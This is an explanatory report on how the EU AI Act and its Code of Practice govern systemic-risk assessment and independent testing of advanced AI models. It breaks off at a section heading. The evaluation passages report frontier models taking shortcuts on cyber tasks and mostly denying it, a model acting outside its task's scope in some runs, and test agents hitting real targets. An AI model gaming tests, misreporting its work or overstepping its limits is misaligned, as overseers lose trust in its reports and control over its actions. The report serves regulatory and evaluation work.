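# Systemic risk assessment and independent expert review of advanced AI models under EU law

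## What EU law requires, and of which models

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that ranks job applicants, but its fifth chapter concerns the general-purpose AI models on which many of those products run. Companies that develop the most capable of these models must look for risks that could spread across the Union, reduce them, and be able to show the European Commission, the EU's executive, how they did so. Systemic risk assessment means finding and judging these risks. Independent expert review means having people outside the company test the model or check the company's conclusions.

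According to its opening recital, the Act is meant to improve the internal market and promote trustworthy AI (European Parliament and Council, 2024). The market purpose helps explain why the duties fall on whoever puts a model on the EU market, and why the means of proving compliance come largely from EU product law.

### General-purpose models and their providers

An AI model is a component of an AI system, which also includes other parts, such as a user interface. A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks competently, and developers can build it into many different products. The large language models behind chatbots are the typical case. The Act's definition contains no numerical threshold, but under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it meets two conditions.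 Its training must have used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (elementary calculations, such as one multiplication), and it must be able to generate text or speech, or produce images or video from a text prompt. This criterion is only indicative. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 operations doesn't count, because transcription is all it does well. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations still counts if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

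The duties fall on the provider, wherever it is based. The provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing a model on the market includes offering it for download, running it as a chatbot, or selling access through a programming interface. The Commission also counts internal use if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the Union. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, and few modifications have so far reached that threshold.

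All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source release lifts some of these duties, but only for models without systemic risk.

### Two ways into the class "with systemic risk"

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale along the chain of companies and users. The impact can result from the model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code) narrows this broad definition to four named risks that every signatory must examine.

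The official text in the European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a general-purpose AI model can be classified as having systemic risk. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It also qualifies if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after a formal warning from its scientific advisers, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the threshold for a general-purpose model.

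Computation is at best a proxy for what a model can do. Writing about the lower threshold, the Commission acknowledged that computation is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Its practical advantage is that a provider can estimate it before there is a model to test.

### Working the compute test

For some large language models of the common transformer design, the Commission accepts this approximation:

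C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training computation, P is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The formula holds for "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate how to correct the parameters. Two hypothetical models illustrate the test.

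- With 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25. The presumption applies.
- With 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, C ≈ 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24. The model stays below it.

Providers may be off by up to 30% of the figure they report. That margin would not change the answer in either example, since the first model would still have used at least 1.26 × 10^25 operations and the second at most 7.8 × 10^24. It matters closer to the 10^25 threshold, where a provider could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25.

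A provider can also calculate the number of operations from its hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they reached. In one of the Commission's examples, 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 processors at half their peak speed come to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At the same rate, 10^25 operations take about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for just over three weeks.

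In general, all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities counts toward the total, including fine-tuning as well as the main training run. Generating synthetic training data that the provider keeps private also counts, even if some of the data is discarded. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100. This can move a model across the threshold. Suppose the developer of the smaller invented model uses another model of the same size to generate training data. Each token takes about 2 × 10^11 operations to generate, so 20 trillion tokens would add 4 × 10^24 operations and bring the total to 10^25, before counting any training on the new data.

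Providers may leave out the compute used for testing, for failed experiments whose only result was what the staff learned, and for generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible. They may also leave out the compute used to train a "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model is taught from the outputs of a larger one. This last exclusion is a weakness because a distilled model can acquire much of its parent's ability while its own compute count stays low.

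### Notification, rebuttal and designation

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Companies allocate computing capacity before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the compute beforehand and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. The notification includes the estimate, to two significant figures, and an explanation of the method.

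A provider can argue in the same notification that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission reads the exception narrowly. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a ground, because in its view a model with good mitigations still poses the risks they address. Evidence that the model is not among the most advanced, such as benchmark results or forecasts of them, might succeed. The duties continue while the Commission decides. If it accepts the argument, they end at that point, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

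The Commission expects the standard for "high-impact capabilities" to rise as the best models improve. But the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until the Commission amends it, which Article 51 requires when technical progress makes that necessary. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original figure. As training runs grow, the presumption will apply to models that are no longer among the most advanced, and their providers will have a stronger case for rebutting it. Conversely, more efficient training may allow a very capable model to fall below the threshold.

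In that second case, the Commission can designate a model as part of the class using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include how autonomously the model acts and what tools it can use. It can also designate a model if the provider failed to notify the Commission of it. A provider whose model was designated on the Annex XIII criteria may ask for a reassessment after six months, with new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of all models in the class and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

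### The four duties

Once a model is in the class, its provider has four further duties under Article 55(1), which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that maintains an online copy of the Act, reproduces in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
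- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

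Because the second duty includes the word "development", providers must assess risk throughout a model's life. The Commission dates that life from the start of the large pre-training run and includes anything the same provider later does to the model, before or after release. The Commission also reads "serious incidents" in the third duty broadly, to include cyberattacks on the model, theft of its parameters, and the model copying its own parameters out of the provider's control.

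These provisions are brief given how much work they require. They do not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is too much. They also do not name an outside tester, which is why there is disagreement about whether independent review is compulsory. Providers have to look for the detail in other documents, which differ in legal weight.

### How the Act, the guidelines, the Code and standards rank

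The Act is legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it authoritatively. Rules that the Commission adopts under powers in the Act, such as a change to the compute threshold, are also binding. The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, but they set out the interpretation the Commission will use in enforcement, so a provider that departs from them should expect to have to defend its own interpretation.

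The Code is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it in a process open to companies, academics and civil society. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the third concerns models with systemic risk, so "the Code" below means that chapter unless the context shows otherwise. In a statement on a Future of Life Institute site, its chairs and vice-chairs describe it as one way to comply with one subset of the Act's obligations. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate for that purpose.

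Harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would be stronger proof of compliance than a code of practice. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code only until a harmonised standard is published. If a provider complies with a harmonised standard, the law presumes that it has met the obligations the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"), and an authority that disagrees has to rebut this.

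The Code does not have the same effect, although it is often assumed to. Its objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a signatory that carried out every measure in the Code could still, in principle, be found in breach of Article 55. Signing has more limited benefits. The Commission focuses its supervision on whether the signatory keeps to the Code, and may treat the commitments it has carried out as a mitigating factor when setting a fine.

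This ranking could still change. The Commission may approve a code through an implementing act, which would give the code general validity across the Union. If standards are late or inadequate, the Commission may also write its own common specifications.

### Who has signed, and what the others must show

The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed 21 signatories of the Code as of September 2026. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and several smaller European firms. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it complies on transparency and copyright. The list overstates how many companies assess systemic risk under the Code. Providers that have no model classed as posing systemic risk, and no plans for one, can leave out the Safety and Security chapter, and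 the list does not show which ones did.

Meta is the most notable provider that has not signed. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reported in July 2025 that the company would not sign, and it was still missing from the list of signatories in September 2026. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were also missing. The European Commission nonetheless states in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that most of the relevant providers have signed.

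A provider that refuses to sign the Code still has all four duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code, non-signatories must report to the AI Office the measures they have taken and explain how those measures satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests that they do this with a gap analysis, which compares their own measures with those in the Code. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. The Code therefore serves as a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and the AI Office is to review the Code at least every two years.

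### The institutions and the outside experts

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. It receives their notifications, incident reports and risk documents, and it chairs a taskforce in which signatories discuss how to apply the Code. The AI Board has one representative from each member state. It advises the Commission and helps member states apply the Act consistently. The Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and can send it formal warnings about systemic risks, called "qualified alerts". According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), Jean Carberry chairs the Board, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the Panel with Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

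Panel members are easy to confuse with two other groups of outsiders. Independent external evaluators test a model under the Code at the provider's invitation, usually before release, and their findings feed into the provider's own risk assessment. Commission-appointed experts evaluate a model on the Commission's behalf under Article 92 and report to the regulator. The Panel as a body advises and warns, but does not test models for companies. The same person can serve in more than one role, since the Commission may appoint experts from the Panel. The risks to independence also differ. The company that granted access may influence an external evaluator, while an appointed expert works for an authority that may later fine that company.

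### The dates

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission could not enforce them, and the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Because the Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's life, updates built on an old training run may also benefit from that longer deadline.

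The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, left the AI Act's timetable for general-purpose models unchanged. The official consolidated text marks every passage that the Omnibus changed, and Articles 51 and 52 are unmarked. The European Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on the original date. Reports that the EU has postponed the Act refer to its rules for high-risk AI systems, which are those in sensitive uses such as recruitment or inside products such as medical devices. The Omnibus responds to delays with those rules, as both the technical standards for high-risk systems and the national bodies that have to check them were late. The Commission had proposed postponing the rules by up to 16 months for sensitive uses and up to 12 months for products.

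## Identifying the systemic risks of a model

The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks begins with identifying them. Under the Code, a signatory analyses only the risks it has identified, and bases all its later tests, safeguards and reports on them. The AI Act defines systemic risk, and Commitment 2 and Appendix 1 of the Code turn that definition into a procedure for identifying risks.

### The definition, element by element

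The European Commission's *Article 3* defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. To be systemic, a risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the Union market, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain.

The last condition is the easiest to apply. If a model gives worse answers to people with foreign-sounding names, every product built on it may do the same.

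The word "specific" in the first condition causes the most difficulty, because it determines how much the law covers. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes three readings. The strictest requires a whole category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, to be unique to the most advanced models. Very little would then qualify, since older models can help attackers too. On the middle reading, a risk such as help with cyberattacks counts if it is significantly greater with the most advanced models than with lesser ones. On the loosest reading, the risk need only arise from something the most advanced models can do, even if other models can do it too. Producing text would be enough, and large-scale discrimination or false information could easily qualify.

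Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broader rule but conclude that the middle reading fits the law best. The Act ties high-impact capabilities to benchmark results and training computation, which would make little sense if the term meant ordinary text generation. An awkward consequence of the middle reading is that a grave risk can fall outside the definition if it is about equally grave in less advanced models.

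Because the Act's legal basis is the EU's power to harmonise the internal market, the definition's reference to the Union market could be read as covering economic effects only. Hacker and colleagues argue for a wider reading, in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes up the market. The definition supports this reading, since it lists harm to fundamental rights among the causes of a significant impact. But it still seems to require some effect on the market, so a provider would need to assess whether there is one. Karathanasis, in *Fitting "Systemic Risks" into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, adds that using both "high-impact" and "significant impact" in one definition makes it easy to confuse the source of a risk with the extent of its effects.

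### How the Code turns the definition into a procedure

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out a two-part procedure for identifying systemic risks. The signatory looks for risks itself, and it must also always include four specified risks.

In the open part, the signatory first lists risks that could stem from the model and might be systemic. It draws them from five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Appendix 1 gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including major accidents, public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, democratic processes, concentration of power and sexual images of children. The signatory must also consider research, incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office or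 the Scientific Panel.

Next, the signatory examines the nature of each candidate. The Code lists three essential characteristics, which repeat the conditions in the Act's definition, and six contributing ones:

- the risk grows with the model's capabilities, or emerges only at the frontier;
- it grows with the model's reach;
- it can materialise faster than anyone can counter it;
- it can set off other systemic risks or a chain reaction;
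- the damage is difficult or impossible to reverse;
- a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The Code does not say how many of these six a risk should have, or how to weigh them against each other.

The signatory also looks at where the risk would come from. Appendix 1 sorts the possible sources into capabilities, propensities, and affordances and other circumstances. A capability is something the model can do, such as finding flaws in software. A propensity is something it tends to do, such as inventing facts or treating groups of people differently. Affordances are what the model's surroundings allow it to do, for instance through access to tools. The other circumstances include the number of users and how easily someone could remove the safeguards. These distinctions matter because how dangerous a capability is depends on the setting. For example, a model that can find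 software flaws poses a greater risk once it can also act on the internet without supervision.

After this analysis, the signatory decides which candidates are systemic risks. It then adds the four "specified" risks, whatever the analysis has shown:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors.
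- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could enable someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

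A signatory must analyse the risk that its model could help someone make weapons, even if it believes the model would be useless for that purpose. It may well conclude that the risk is low, but only on the basis of that analysis.

If the meaning of Appendix 1 is unclear, signatories are to interpret it in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle, particularly for risks on which the available data are still inconclusive. Signatories recognise that they should consider trends in adoption and research, so a provider that expects its number of users to triple in a year should not base its list of risks on how many it has now.

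### Writing a risk scenario

For each identified risk, the signatory must develop scenarios, which the Code defines as those "in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". Their number and level of detail must be "appropriate", but the Code prescribes no format. In the following scenario for cyber offence, everything except the description of the actor is invented, including the numbers.

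| Part of the scenario | Content |
|---|---|
| Actor | A criminal group of about ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend |
| Model capability | The model finds unknown flaws in widely used software and turns them into working attacks with little human direction |
| Path to harm | The group gets around the model's safeguards, finds a flaw in a program for maintaining hospital computers remotely, and uses the model to attack many hospitals at once |
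| Affected parties | Patients whose treatment is delayed, the hospitals, and the company that supplies the program |
| Spread across the EU | Hospitals in eight member states use the program, so national response teams face the same emergency at the same time and can't easily help each other |

The description of the actor follows the Code's glossary, which uses it for outside attackers who might try to break into the provider's own systems. The Code does not require the same profile here, but a provider that must defend against such attackers can hardly dismiss them as unrealistic.

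Each part of the scenario gives the provider something to check. The actor matters most for testing, because the Code requires evaluators to match the skills of the relevant misusers when they try to elicit a model's capabilities. If the scenario featured only a lone beginner, evaluators could test the model with only a beginner's skills. The path to harm shows where a safeguard might stop the attack. The provider can compare the number of member states in the scenario with the supplier's customer list.

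The scenario also needs a comparison to establish that the risk is specific to advanced models. Suppose that, in the available time, the same group could attack three hospitals with an older model and 60 with the new one. The 57 additional hospitals, rather than all 60, are the evidence that the new capability matters. A provider would normally need several scenarios for cyber offence, since a state intelligence service and an inexperienced individual would benefit from different kinds of help.

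### A risk outside the fixed list

A provider might learn that its model powers several companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner to the user, and that some users become dependent on them or get worse during a mental health crisis. None of the four specified risks clearly covers this. Harmful manipulation comes closest, but the Code describes it as a "strategic distortion" that targets large populations or powerful people, and a chatbot can harm a lonely user without anyone planning it.

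The risk is a candidate because the Code names public mental health as an example. Several of the listed sources of risk are also present: the model's ability to persuade, its unreliability in unusual situations and its number of users. The harm can spread along the value chain because many companion products run on the same model. If those products have many users in the Union, the impact on the market is also plausible.

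It is much harder to decide whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, because people also form attachments to chatbots that run on older models. In a hypothetical case, ten million people in the Union use companion products. If 2 in 10,000 of them suffer serious harm in a year when the products run on less advanced models, and 3 in 10,000 when they run on the most advanced ones, the expected number of people harmed rises from 2,000 to 3,000. On the middle reading of "specific", the provider has to decide whether this 50% increase is significant, and the Code gives no figure. If the rate were 3 in 10,000 with both kinds of model, 3,000 people would still be harmed, but the risk would probably not be systemic in the legal sense.

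The contributing characteristics also do not determine whether the harm is a systemic risk. The harm clearly grows with reach, some of it, such as a suicide, is irreversible, and it could appear quickly if an update changed how the model talks to everyone at once. But it builds up over many separate conversations and does not depend on a few decisive events. Two providers could therefore follow the procedure in good faith and reach different answers.

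In practice, providers will rarely have such clear rates. They'll have complaints, incident reports and perhaps a few studies, and these may not distinguish between models. Given the Code's precautionary principle, the better course is then to keep the risk on the list and investigate it, rather than exclude it for lack of data.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

Critics objected to the Code's choice of risks from the first draft onwards. The Centre for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, complained that the draft neglected documented harm to fundamental rights "in favor of theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" (CDT, 2024). Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, predicted in its comment *EU AI Act* that risks with better recent evidence would receive too few resources.

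The conflict sharpened in March 2025, when the third draft changed its second category of risks from "additional" to "optional", according to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*. Several politicians who had negotiated the AI Act protested. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues wrote to the responsible Commissioner that voluntary assessment of risks to rights and democracy "was never the intention" of their agreement. They argued that the drafters had confused which models the law covers with which risks their providers must assess. In their view, capabilities matter for deciding whether a model is covered. Once it is, its provider must assess every systemic risk it may pose, with no further filter for severity.

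The fullest account of the drafters' reasons is in an open letter that disputes them, signed by civil society groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute and Article 19. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) responds to three of the drafters' arguments. One was that the Code should make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already had. The signatories answered that all but one of those frameworks failed to address human rights meaningfully, so adopting their scope would carry the gap into the Code.

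Another argument was that harm to rights arises mostly in finished products. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters explained that a model has many uses its developer does not know about, so the firms building those applications should answer for human rights violations. This is reasonable when a bank uses a chatbot to unlawfully reject loan applicants. It is less convincing when the model acquired a bias in training and carries it into every product, because the bank can't retrain the model and may not be able to detect the bias. The letter makes a similar point and adds that the Act gives model providers their own duties, regardless of anyone else's.

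The drafters' case is strongest on the remaining point, the legal definition. Article 55 requires providers to assess "systemic risks", which the Act defines as risks specific to high-impact capabilities. The negotiators therefore reject a filter that is in the text they agreed. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs mention "challenging legal constraints" and ask the Commission to confirm that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. The European Commission also maintains that the Code cannot extend the obligations in the Act. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objects that this link to capabilities excludes many risks to rights. It describes the effect fairly, but its objection is largely to the Act rather than the Code.

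International practice gives limited support to the Code's choice of four specified risks. The Code says that these risks take account of international approaches, as the Act's recitals require. But the official text in the European Commission's *Recital 110* names harmful bias, discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The drafters selected from this list, and the recital alone does not explain why they left out discrimination.

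As a compromise, the final Code dropped the optional category and put fundamental rights among the five types of risk that every signatory must consider, but did not add them to the four specified risks. *GPAI Code of Practice*, by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, welcomes the result and considers that the text no longer treats these risks as secondary. Hacker and colleagues still see a gap, because it remains uncertain whether providers will assess discrimination or false output in practice. Both views are right, but about different stages of the procedure. A signatory must now consider risks to fundamental rights when it lists candidate risks, but it can still conclude that those to fundamental rights are not systemic.

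Companies have a great deal of discretion in identifying systemic risks. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act uses systemic risk as a stand-in for uncertainty about what these models will do, and leaves private actors to decide what the term covers. The AI Office can challenge a signatory's conclusion, but because the Code sets no threshold for "specific", the Office would have to argue each case on the evidence.

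### What "systemic" means in finance and platform law

In finance, systemic risk is the risk that a whole system collapses. If one bank fails, its creditors can't pay their own debts, and the losses spread from institution to institution. The EU's 2010 regulation on financial oversight describes it as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy. The AI Act uses the borrowed term differently. Under the Act, a model can pose a systemic risk by helping one group carry out one very destructive attack, without any chain of failures. The Code treats a chain reaction as only a contributing characteristic of systemic risk.

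Hacker and colleagues regard this as a loss, since research on finance has focused on how the parts of a system interact. For example, if many banks used different models trained on similar data, those models might all make the same mistake in a crisis, and assessing one model at a time could easily miss this. The Code lists interactions with other AI models as a possible source of risk, but a provider usually knows little about its competitors' models or where customers use them.

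The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is closer in subject. It applies its systemic risk duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. It has no general definition of systemic risk, and instead lists four areas that these companies must assess:

- illegal content;
- fundamental rights;
- civic debate, elections and public security;
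- gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can't leave discrimination out of its risk assessment just because smaller platforms have the same problem. It also doesn't have to show an effect on the market, although the law rests on the same internal-market power as the AI Act. Benifei and colleagues used this comparison to argue that the AI Act needs no further filter either. The comparison shows that EU lawmakers could have written a rule without one, but they chose different words for AI models.

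The two laws overlap when a platform builds a model into its service. A recital of the AI Act suggests presuming that a very large platform has met the corresponding AI duties through its platform assessment, unless significant risks emerge that the platform law does not cover. Hacker and colleagues warn that this works only if the assessment considers the model and the platform together. They cite the chatbot Grok, which produced intimate images of people without their consent at scale on X. Assessing only the model that created the images, or only the platform that spread them, would have understated the harm.

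### Signs of a poor identification

The most obvious warning sign is a list that contains only the four specified risks. The provider may have examined other risks and rejected them for good reasons, but it should have recorded those reasons. If the list omits discrimination, the provider should be able to show that it compared its model with less advanced ones and found no significant difference. Simply stating that the risk is "not specific to high-impact capabilities" repeats the legal test without applying it.

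Templates can encourage this kind of narrowing. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample by the testing organisation METR, draws mainly on the Code and takes the perspective of a developer concerned with "potential catastrophic risks". METR warns that the sample may not fully follow the Code. A provider that adopted the same perspective would have little reason to look for harm that builds up gradually across millions of users.

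Vague scenarios are harder to spot. No one can test the scenario "A malicious actor uses the model to carry out a cyberattack", for example. It doesn't specify how skilled the attacker is, what the model contributes or how much damage would follow, so almost any test result would be compatible with it.

Vague scenarios can also help a provider avoid work on later models. Under the Code, a new model can qualify as similarly safe to an earlier one, which relieves the provider of some duties, only if the provider foresees no "materially different" risk scenario. The broader the original scenario, the easier to fit a new model into it. Even a new model that could attack dozens of hospitals without human help would fit the one-sentence cyberattack scenario above, and the provider would have to rely on the Code's other conditions, such as benchmark scores, to notice the change.

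## Measuring and estimating the risks

Once a signatory has a concrete scenario, such as the invented attack on hospitals in eight member states, it has to work out how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Under Commitment 3 of the Code, it does this in steps for each systemic risk it has identified. It gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, tests the model, works out how the harm could come about, and estimates its probability and severity. It also monitors the model after release. The steps may overlap, and the signatory may return to an earlier one after a surprising test result.

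The signatory must complete this analysis before it places the model on the market. During development, the signatory also runs quicker tests, for example whenever the training computation reaches a set level. These quicker tests don't have to meet the quality standards in Appendix 3.

### Information from outside the model

The Code suggests literature reviews, market analyses, incident databases, forecasts, and interviews with experts or with people the model may affect. In the hospital scenario, the signatory would want to know how often criminal groups attack hospitals, how often they succeed, and how much the damage costs. It would also check whether the same help is already available from a model that anyone can download.

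This information shapes the tests and supplies figures that testing the model cannot, such as the number of attempted attacks per year. Those figures come from a time when attackers had weaker tools, so they may be out of date by the time the model is released.

### What each kind of test can show

The signatory chooses its own test methods, but they must be "at least state-of-the-art". Samwald and colleagues define that term as the forefront of research, beyond best practice, so a test every competitor already uses may not be enough. Some testing must also be open-ended, with evaluators looking for behaviour that nobody predicted.

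Question sets measure what a model knows. They are cheap to run, and every model can answer the same questions, which helps to show whether a risk is specific to the most advanced ones. But a high score in virology doesn't show that a beginner could use the model's answers in a laboratory. Several question sets may also measure much the same thing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks (standard tests with a common scoring method). Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. A provider whose model passes all eight benchmarks therefore has fewer than eight independent pieces of evidence. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were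 enough to recover the full score.

In agent tasks, the model gets tools and a goal, such as breaking into a simulated company network. These tasks show whether it can carry a plan through many steps, but not how it would fare against defenders whom the simulation leaves out. The score can also mislead, because a model may find a shortcut that earns points without the skill being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looked for such shortcuts when it gave cyber tasks to five leading models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five took shortcuts and most denied it when questioned. Evaluators therefore have to check the record of the model's actions as well as its score.

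In red-teaming, testers look for weaknesses by trying to make the model misbehave. One success proves that a weakness exists, but the model may still have weaknesses if these testers find none in the time they have. Their results also don't give a reliable estimate of how often the model misbehaves, because they change their approach as they learn.

A human uplift study comes closest to measuring what the signatory needs to know, which is how much the model adds to what people can already do. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model and compare the results. Such studies need many participants. For example, if 10 of 100 people succeed without the model and 20 of 100 succeed with it, the measured gain is ten percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 20. Researchers also can't let volunteers build a weapon, so they use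 a harmless substitute task. Volunteers may also be less persistent than real attackers.

### Validity, reproducibility and the number of runs

Appendix 3.1 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. A test has internal validity if its result is accurate for the test setting. A signatory can show this by using large enough samples, keeping test questions out of the training data and varying the prompts. External validity means the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test, so the signatory should document how the test environment differs from real use. Reproducibility means other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A test can have one of these qualities without another. For example, a multiple-choice exam is easy to reproduce but may be a poor guide to what happens in a laboratory.

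Sample size is part of internal validity, and small samples are less reassuring than they look. Suppose that evaluators run an attack task 50 times and the model never succeeds (the numbers are invented). The true success rate, p, could still be well above zero. To find the highest rate that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence, they look for the p at which 50 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

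(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The evaluators can therefore rule out a success rate above about 6%, but not one of 3% or 5%. At a rate of 5.8%, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs, so bringing it down to 1% takes about 300 runs without a success, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. Doing that many runs is easy with short questions but expensive with agent tasks that take hours.

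The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the 50 runs are ten repeats of five tasks, they are weaker evidence of how the model would do on a sixth task. The limit also applies only to the model as the evaluators set it up, and someone with better tools might succeed far more often.

Evaluations of a few dozen runs inform judgments about advanced models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns an AISI cyber evaluation of the company's model Claude Mythos 5, which took actions outside the scope of its task in nine of 43 runs. That is 21%, but by a standard calculation the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. If the true rate had been 2%, there would have been a 42% chance of seeing no such actions in 43 runs.

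### Elicitation and the skill of likely misusers

Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to bring out the most a model can do. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Appendix 3.2 therefore requires techniques that reduce this danger, such as giving the model more computing time, better tools and more carefully written instructions, or training it further for the task. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute found that scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools, remains a key factor in what the most advanced systems can do.

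The Code sets two minimum standards for this effort. Evaluators must at least match the elicitation skills of the misusers in the risk scenario, and they must test the model in a setting that matches its expected use. Two generalists who spend a week writing prompts would fall well short of the professional group in the hospital scenario. If anyone can download the model's parameters, misusers can also retrain it, so evaluators should too. Under the second standard, a provider planning to sell a coding agent can't test the model only as a chatbot.

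Few evaluators can spend months on one scenario. When they have less time, the signatory should treat the measured capability as a lower limit and allow for what a better-resourced group might achieve. The Code lists under-elicitation among the uncertainties that the safety margin must cover.

Realistic tests can be dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given agents internet access in a cyber evaluation because an attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents took actions against real targets outside the test. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its evaluation work only after it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests. A closed environment is safer but less like a real attack, so evaluators who use one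 need to account for some loss of external validity when they interpret a low score.

### How much of the risk list public benchmarks cover

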